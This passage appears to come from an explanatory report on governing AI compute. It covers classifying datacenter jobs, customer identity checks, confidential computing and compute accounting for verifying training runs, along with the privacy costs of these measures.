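Film rendering looks different too, because each GPU can work on its own frame and the servers exchange little data. A streamed game should be even easier to recognize, because the server sends the player a steady 25 megabits or so of video per second. Numerical precision can also help, since AI usually uses shorter, less exact numbers than other software. Heim and colleagues think this distinguishes AI from most scientific computing, and "possibly" from gaming.

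Newer training methods make it harder to distinguish training a model from running one. A provider that looked one by one at the machines training INTELLECT-2 would have mistaken about 80% of the computing for ordinary use of a finished model, because most of the machines were only attempting problems. Classifiers need updating whenever methods change like this, even if no customer is trying to evade detection.

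Automatic classification of computing jobs has worked well in tests under easy conditions. Heim and colleagues cite programs trained on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. These programs distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Studies of other kinds of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, in some cases using only power measurements.

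These figures don't show how well a provider could pick out a forbidden training run. Telling one AI architecture from another is a different task from telling training from rendering. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Nobody was trying to disguise a job. Doing so usually makes the job less efficient, which is a serious deterrent when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, but a government with a secret project might accept the loss.

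A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs a month, and ten of them are training runs that customers should have reported but didn't. If the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of the unreported runs and about 500 other jobs. If the provider first excluded jobs too small to matter, leaving 100 that included all ten unreported runs, the classifier would flag the same nine or ten but only four or five others.

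The size of a customer's order is therefore the most useful signal, and customers can't easily fake it because they have to order and pay for the chips. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed. Those assumptions actually give a figure of about 38,000, but very few customers rent even that many.

This also makes any move of games and design work into datacenters less of a problem for oversight. A player or an architect uses one GPU at a time, so a provider looking for large training runs can ignore them. Big rendering jobs would still need checking, but a film studio could declare them in advance, as Heim and colleagues recommend for all large jobs.

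### Confidential computing

Some facts about a job never show up in outside measurements, such as which data a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. Confidential computing could prove some of them without giving the provider the customer's files. It works in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each processor, and anyone can check signatures made with it.
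2. The processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area that the provider's own software can't read.
3. When a program loads, the processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program.
4. The processor signs the hash with its secret key.
5. A regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already examined.

Unlike code signing, this lets the chip run whatever the customer chooses, and the chip signs a record of it. If the law required a particular safety test, the developer could show the regulator, without revealing the model's weights, that the approved test program had run on the model and produced a certain score.

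Nvidia's H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and cloud companies sell it to customers who want secrecy. Using it to produce evidence for regulators is much less advanced. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that several organizations were developing software for this, but no method had been fully tested in commercial use. One technique for proving which data went into a model still required the developer to show sensitive data to the person checking.

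Keeping a computation secret without proving anything about it makes it harder for the provider to tell what the customer is computing, because the provider can't take measurements inside the chip and gets no other information in return. The provider would still know how many chips the customer had, for how long, and how much power they drew.

The proof also depends on trusting whoever made the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that features built into chips could eventually give the most exact evidence of what a developer did. But a Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American company had left no hidden way to forge the signatures. Older chips without good security might also need replacing.

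### Adding up a cluster's work

According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to confirm both that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is and that no large amount of undeclared work is taking place. Compute accounting checks for undeclared work inside known datacenters by testing whether the declared jobs add up to everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues have in mind clusters of thousands of chips running for months, but a smaller cluster can illustrate the method.

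Suppose a datacenter has 1,000 H100s. In 30 days they can supply:

1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 chip-hours

The operator declares the following:

| Use | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model | 300 | 20 | 144,000 |
| Running a chatbot | 400 | 30 | 288,000 |
| Rendering a film | 200 | 15 | 72,000 |
| Out of service | 100 | 30 | 72,000 |
| **Total** | | | **576,000** |

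That leaves 144,000 chip-hours, which the operator explains by saying that the training chips stood idle for ten days and the rendering chips for fifteen. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and far less when idle, so a power meter can test the explanation. If the chips were in fact working at 40% of their rated speed, they performed:

144,000 × 3,600 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about twenty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval for a training run.

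An operator could also overstate how much computing its declared work needed. If the chatbot really needed only 200,000 chip-hours, the other 88,000 could hide about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of something else, and the power readings would look normal. The inspectors would therefore rerun parts of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They would also need a good estimate of how efficiently each kind of job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

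Small measurement errors also matter. If inspectors can measure the cluster's total work only to within 5%, 36,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, enough for about 5 × 10²² FLOP. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a 5% error could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, five times the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The largest datacenters therefore need the most exact accounting, even though they are the easiest to find.

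Graphics work would complicate the inspection, because rerunning part of a film's rendering job would require access to the unreleased film. It may be simpler to keep such work on separate GPUs that lack fast links and so are poorly suited to training large models.

### What is in use and what is not

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Billing records, basic monitoring and closing accounts | In everyday use |
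| Confidential computing for secrecy | On sale |
| Lists of remote users for certain chip exports to China | In force since January 2026 |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Tested in research |
| Confidential computing as evidence for regulators | Prototypes |
| KYC for all very large customers, and shared reporting | Proposed |
| Compute accounting with power sensors and trusted clusters | Proposed, with parts still to design |

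Providers could put the KYC proposals into practice fairly quickly, since they mostly need paperwork and staff. Compute accounting needs new equipment that rival governments would have to examine and accept. Baker and colleagues also propose devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Neither technology exists in a suitable form yet.

In the meantime, people may be a better source of information than sensors. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. These methods would be especially useful where a company trains AI in its own datacenter, with no outside provider to check on it.

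### The cost in privacy

Identity checks create new collections of sensitive data. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would hold the home address, date of birth and identity-document number of each beneficial owner and key employee. This is a modest intrusion for a few dozen large AI companies. The 2024 proposal would have reached much further. A provider has to ask all its customers where they are from in order to identify every foreign one.

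Outside measurements can also reveal confidential information. A competitor could infer from a developer's power use and chip orders when the developer's next model is likely to be ready, and many cloud companies develop AI themselves. Heim and colleagues accept that detailed measurements could also reveal something about a customer's data. They suggest that providers keep most of what they collect to themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

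Foreign customers may worry more about the US government than about the provider. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. One solution would be for American providers to report on a European customer to that customer's own government, which could then share some of the information with Washington.

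How much privacy customers lose depends mostly on the size of the job a government wants to detect. A search for training runs on the scale of GPT-4 affects a few companies that already negotiate contracts with their providers. But a single H100 can fine-tune a model with 33 billion weights on several dozen books' worth of text in about an hour and a half. To catch someone using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, a provider would have to identify nearly everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon and look at what they were running.
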